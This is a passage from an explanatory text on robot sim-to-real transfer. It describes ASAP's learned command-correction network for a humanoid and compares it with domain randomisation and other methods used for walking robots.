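SimOpt can correct a simulator only by adjusting its parameters, so it could not make the forces in the robotic fish's simulated fluid depend on past motion. The real trials would at least reveal the problem, because even the best parameters would match them poorly.

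### Learning a correction for humanoids

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) corrected the simulator without choosing parameters in advance. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletes' movements, such as jumps with a half turn. They first trained policies in simulation with basic domain randomisation, ran them on the real robot, and recorded its movements with motion capture and its own sensors.

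When they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. They then trained a second network, $\pi^\Delta$, to adjust each command so that the simulated robot would follow the recording. The corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state, $a_t$ the policy's command and $f_{\text{sim}}$ the original simulator. The team kept the correction fixed and continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. The finished policy runs on the robot without the correction, because the real robot already has the real physics.

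Gao and colleagues give the example of motors that are weaker than the simulator assumes. The robot can jump in simulation but not in reality, so the second network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot fails too. For instance, if a real motor produces only 80% of the expected torque and the policy sets a target angle 0.5 radians ahead, the correction would move that target back by about 0.1 radians. With further training, the policy then learns a jump that works with weak motors.

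Gao and colleagues compared the method with domain randomisation, fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements, and learning a correction to the robot's motion instead of its commands. They report that the method had a lower tracking error than all three in transfers from Isaac Gym to two other simulators and to the real G1. The simulated tests used movements at three levels of difficulty. Like Xie and colleagues, they object that domain randomisation can make policies too cautious for agile movement.

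A learned correction can also remove systematic exploits that randomisation would leave in place. If a policy relies on a simulator error, the real robot fails where the simulated one succeeds, and the correction learns from that difference. But the correction is also a learned model, so a policy may exploit its errors in movements the real robot has never made. The team penalised large corrections, which limits how far they can distort the physics. The correction also acts only through the joints, so it cannot change the path of the robot's centre of mass while the robot is in the air.

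### What walking robots use now

Most of these systems combine several methods. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) already simulated ANYmal's motors with a learned network and also randomised friction, added sensor noise and disturbed the robot during training. ASAP uses randomisation to train the first policies that run on the robot, then uses real data to improve them. The data would be hard to collect without those first policies, since a robot that falls immediately produces few useful recordings.

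When recordings are scarce, random forces can reduce the amount of tuning needed. *HiLo* used a few lines of code to replace a long list of random parameters with random torques and a random delay. Cha and colleagues kept only the random delay alongside their state-dependent forces. They also penalised jerky commands, hard impacts and wasted energy, much as DeXtreme penalised large or sudden commands.

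Designers now commonly test walking policies in a second physics engine before running them on the robot, and PolySim trains in several engines at once. OpenAI's method widens the randomisation ranges automatically, which is another way to avoid making them too wide for the policy to learn from.

Wide randomisation ranges remain useful when one policy has to control many different robots. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* randomises the simulated robot's shape as well as its physics. Its policy controlled four-legged robots from the 12 kg A1 to the 50 kg ANYmal in simulation, and also worked on a real ANYmal. A correction learned from one robot's recordings would be of little use here, because the other robots have different bodies and motors.
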